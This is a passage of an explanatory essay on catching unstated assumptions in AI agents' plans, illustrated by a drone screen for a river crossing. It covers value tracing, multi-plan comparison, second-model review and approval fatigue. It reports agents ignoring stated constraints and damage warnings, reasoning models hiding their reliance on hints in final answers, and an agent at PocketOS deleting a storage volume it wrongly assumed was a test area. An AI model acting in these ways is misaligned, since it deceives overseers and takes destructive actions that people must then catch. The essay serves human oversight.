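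In some tasks where the cycle worsened the results, the plan named the right constraint, but the agent ignored it and the checking stage did not detect the error. The cycle also did not help two weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. A headquarters would have to test the cycle with its own model before relying on it.

### Tracing every value to its source

A tracing program can find assumptions that the agent fails to identify. It searches the order, the parent order and the databases for each value in the drafted tool calls. It records the source of each value it finds and marks the rest as assumed. In the crossing plan, it would mark 04:00, 08:00 and the five-kilometre radius.

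The program needs rules for what counts as a source. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents, accepts values that follow by simple arithmetic or a standard mapping, such as the code "ORD" for Chicago O'Hare. Without a rule like this, the program would treat every conversion from local time to Zulu as an invented value.

Tracing checks only the values in the plan, so it can't detect an omission, such as the agent never planning to warn the air-defence crew on the far bank. Finding a value in a source also doesn't prove that the value is correct. The numbers of all four drones appear in yesterday's roster, so the program would pass them unless it also checked the roster's date.

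Language models have both kinds of trouble when they do the checking. In *Judges Follow the Reference*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested seven models as judges of the values in tool calls. The judges were less likely to accept a correct value if the text they were given didn't state it. In one set of tests, they accepted correct default settings 14 to 51 percentage points less often than correct values from the user's request. An officer relying on such a judge would get false alarms.

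In another test, the researchers put the source of the correct value in a part of the record the judge couldn't see, and left a wrong value visible. When the source was visible, four judges ranked correct values above wrong ones 92% to nearly 100% of the time. With the source hidden, they did so 40% to 49% of the time, slightly worse than chance.

The researchers also showed the judges every passage in the record that contained each wrong value. Three of the four judges then accepted between 28 and 49 of the 59 wrong values, while the fourth, the largest model, accepted two. A checker that searched for "drone 4" and found the old roster could make the same mistake.

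Their remedy is to have a separate model read the full record without seeing the proposed value. It writes down what the value should be and where it comes from, and the judge compares this with the proposed value. On the test with the hidden source, this raised the judges' ranking accuracy to at least 98%. For the crossing order, the separate model should write that no record contains a radius. If it invented a radius instead, the judge would probably follow it.

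### Comparing several plans

Several agents can also plan independently from the same order. A program then compares the purposes, times, areas and forces in their plans. If one plan uses a radius of five kilometres, another uses two and a third stays on the near bank, the order probably doesn't specify the boundary. *LHAW* similarly sorted gaps by running each task several times. Wu describes an earlier system, ClarifyGPT, that detects ambiguous software requests by checking whether the generated code is consistent.

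This comparison misses every assumption that all the plans share, and the most common assumptions are the most likely to be shared. Suppose 90% of plans would treat the order's times as Zulu. Three independent plans would all do so about 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). The headquarters would need 22 plans for a 90% chance of seeing at least one that differed.

Real models are less independent than this. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, gave ten models 280 chains of software work, each with 20 requests that built on one another. On the first attempt, all ten failed on the same 16% of the chains. If their failures had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one chain. Models from different companies can therefore share weaknesses, so plans that agree may all contain the same mistake.

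### Review by a second model

A reviewing model receives the order and the plan, but not the first model's reasoning. It lists every assumption the plan depends on, and the harness adds any new entries to the first model's list.

Combining two models helped in Wu's experiments. On the full set of 180 programming tasks, two models working separately found 75% and 73% of the assumptions on a reference list, and their combined list covered 82%. But an assumption counted as a match if it was of the right general kind. When it also had to describe the same decision as the reference entry, F1 for the combined list fell from 0.82 to 0.66.

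Even those figures may be too favourable, because GPT-4o wrote the reference list. Two developers checked its entries for 30 of the tasks and found nearly all of them valid, but any assumption GPT-4o missed would not have been on the list for them to check.

AI reviewers do badly when they have to give a verdict on a whole piece of work. When Cuadron and Gupta asked models whether finished code was correct, the models were right 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Their review tests included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5. Reviewing code for errors isn't the same as looking for unstated premises in a plan, but the result is a reason not to let a second model's approval replace the officer's.

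An objection is also more useful if it is specific. Agents repaired between a tenth and a third of their mistakes when they learned only that their work had failed a check, and between a quarter and a half when they also learned which test had failed. A reviewer at headquarters should therefore identify the doubtful assumption rather than just reject the plan.

### The list for the northern crossing

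Here is a list for the crossing order. The confidence figures are invented.

| | Purpose | Timing | Boundaries | Forces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premise | The drones only watch and warn | The convoy crosses soon after dawn, so the drones fly from 04:00 to 08:00 Zulu | The drones may fly within five kilometres of the crossing, on both banks | Drones 1 to 4 are available |
| Source | The agent's reading of "screen" | The agent's own guess | The agent's own guess | Yesterday's roster |
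| Confidence | 85% | 50% | 90% | 80% |
| Consequence if wrong | Other traffic blocks the road | The convoy crosses without a screen | A drone enters another unit's area or crosses a border | Another unit loses a drone it was counting on |
| How to check | Ask the officer | Look for the convoy's movement order, then ask | Check the parent order and the map of unit boundaries, then ask | Query the live drone system |
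| Who must approve | The officer | The officer | The officer and whoever controls the far bank | Nobody if the system confirms it, otherwise the unit that holds the drone |
| Does execution wait? | No, watching can begin | No, but the patrol starts early | Flights over the far bank wait | Each drone waits for the query |

The agent can remove the assumption about forces before the officer sees the list. The assumption fails doctrine's test of necessity because the live system shows that drone 4 has moved to another unit, leaving three drones.

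The agent can't look up the purpose, but it can start watching the road while it waits to hear whether the officer also wants other traffic held back. It can start at 02:00 Zulu instead of 04:00, which uses more flying time but means the drones will be in place if the convoy comes early.

The boundary entry has the highest confidence and probably the worst consequence. If the agent sorted the list by its own doubts, this entry would come last. Sorted by consequence, it comes first, and the officer might receive this:

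> Drones 1 to 3 will patrol the near bank from 02:00 Zulu. They will only watch and warn. No drones will fly over the far bank until you approve it. The order does not include the convoy's crossing time. Could you confirm it?

If the officer replies that the convoy crosses at 06:00 local time (03:00 Zulu), the agent has to check the whole plan again, since the new time may also affect which drone flies when and whether its battery will last. Wu's experiments show the risk of changing only one part. When a model rewrote only the code linked to a revised assumption, 83% of the programs were still valid code, compared with all of them when it rewrote the whole program. Most failures occurred because a change to one part had invalidated another.

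### Premises that never reach the list

A list of assumptions may be incomplete because a model's account of its reasoning can omit something that influenced it. Researchers test for this by adding a hint to a question and checking whether a model that follows the hint mentions it. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues found that reasoning models mentioned their reliance on hints less than 20% of the time.

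The omission may occur mostly when the model writes its final answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested open-weight reasoning models. A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' thinking text but only about 28.6% of their answers. If planning agents behave similarly, a harness could find more assumptions by searching the thinking text than by relying on the final message.

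These results are only a rough guide to gaps in orders, because a hint is something the model has read, while the five-kilometre radius appeared nowhere in the order. A keyword search can also count a passing mention as an admission.

Still, unstated premises sometimes appear in an agent's reasoning. *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that considered a solution that met the requirement, then chose a different one because of a preference that the task didn't state. It made this choice before it wrote any code, so a reviewer with access to its reasoning could have questioned the preference in time.

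An agent may fail to follow even a complete list, because a model can restate its task correctly and then act against it. The harness should therefore compare each tool call with the approved list. If the list includes "near bank only" and the agent requests a point across the river, the harness can reject the call.

### Long lists and approval by habit

The programs in Wu's tests averaged about 11 lines of code and 3.8 assumptions on the reference list. At that rate, a 300-line plan would contain more than 100 assumptions, though the rate might be lower for longer plans. An officer who took 20 seconds to check each of 100 entries would need over half an hour. About a fifth of the entries on the combined list from two models matched nothing on the reference list, so the officer might use some of that time checking assumptions that the plan didn't make.

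After enough harmless entries, the officer may start approving the list without reading it. Claude Code users approve 93% of permission requests, which may be a sign of the same habit. Ji and colleagues say that Anthropic gave approval fatigue as a reason for introducing a mode that asks for fewer approvals.

The 93% approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because a careful user would also approve 93% of requests if that many were safe. Detecting approval by habit would require measuring how often users approve harmful requests.

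If officers did approve everything, having the list would be worse than having no list. In the earlier boundary example, an officer who reads the list but catches no errors raises the average cost from 10 to 11, and may also become more confident in the plan.

### Ranking entries and blocking irreversible steps

One reply to these objections is to list the assumptions with the worst consequences first. In Wu's system, the model labels each assumption as low, medium or high severity, and a person can change the label. But Wu's experiments don't measure whether the model's labels are right.

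There is some reason to doubt an agent's judgment of risk, since agents in UnderSpecBench largely ignored warnings of widespread damage. A headquarters could instead have people rate the risk of each tool in advance. *EVA-Bench* similarly scores an invented value as more serious in a tool that changes a record than in a harmless search, even if the change succeeds.

Entries can also be ranked by whether knowing about them would change the officer's next instruction. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026) makes a similar comparison in software work, between the instructions that follow from an agent's report alone and those that follow once the missing facts are restored. The boundary entry would clearly change the officer's instruction, but the drones' exact altitude might not, so it could go at the bottom of the list.

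Ranking the assumptions can't help if an important one is missing from the list. Wu's models were worst at finding assumptions about security, with F1 scores of about 0.5, compared with about 0.77 for all types. The tests included only five security assumptions, so the 0.5 figure is rough. But one security assumption could matter more than dozens about the format of a table.

The other reply is to require approval only for steps that can't be undone. The agent could read the map and patrol the near bank at once, but would need approval to fly over the far bank. The officer would face one or two decisions instead of a hundred, and might give each more attention. Ji and colleagues propose compulsory confirmation for irreversible or very broad actions, and suggest that the operating system enforce it so that it doesn't depend on the model's compliance. They did not test whether this makes people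 more careful.

People would have to decide in advance which steps count as irreversible, because the agent may misjudge them. The agent at PocketOS assumed it was deleting something in a test area. A rule that blocked every deletion of a storage volume would have stopped it regardless.

Some steps also become irreversible over time. The officer can change the flight schedule freely until the convoy reaches the river, but not afterwards. The timing entry therefore needs a deadline and a safe default, such as starting the near-bank patrol at 02:00 Zulu if nobody has replied.

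A list of assumptions works only if the officers reviewing it catch enough of the errors. The Air Force's figures from its planning experiments don't measure this, because they count viable plans rather than the faults that reviewing officers found. A headquarters could measure it in an exercise by planting false assumptions in some of the lists, such as an outdated drone position or a boundary on the wrong side of the river. If officers caught less than the 60% needed in the earlier example, the agent should ask about the boundary instead of listing an assumption about it.
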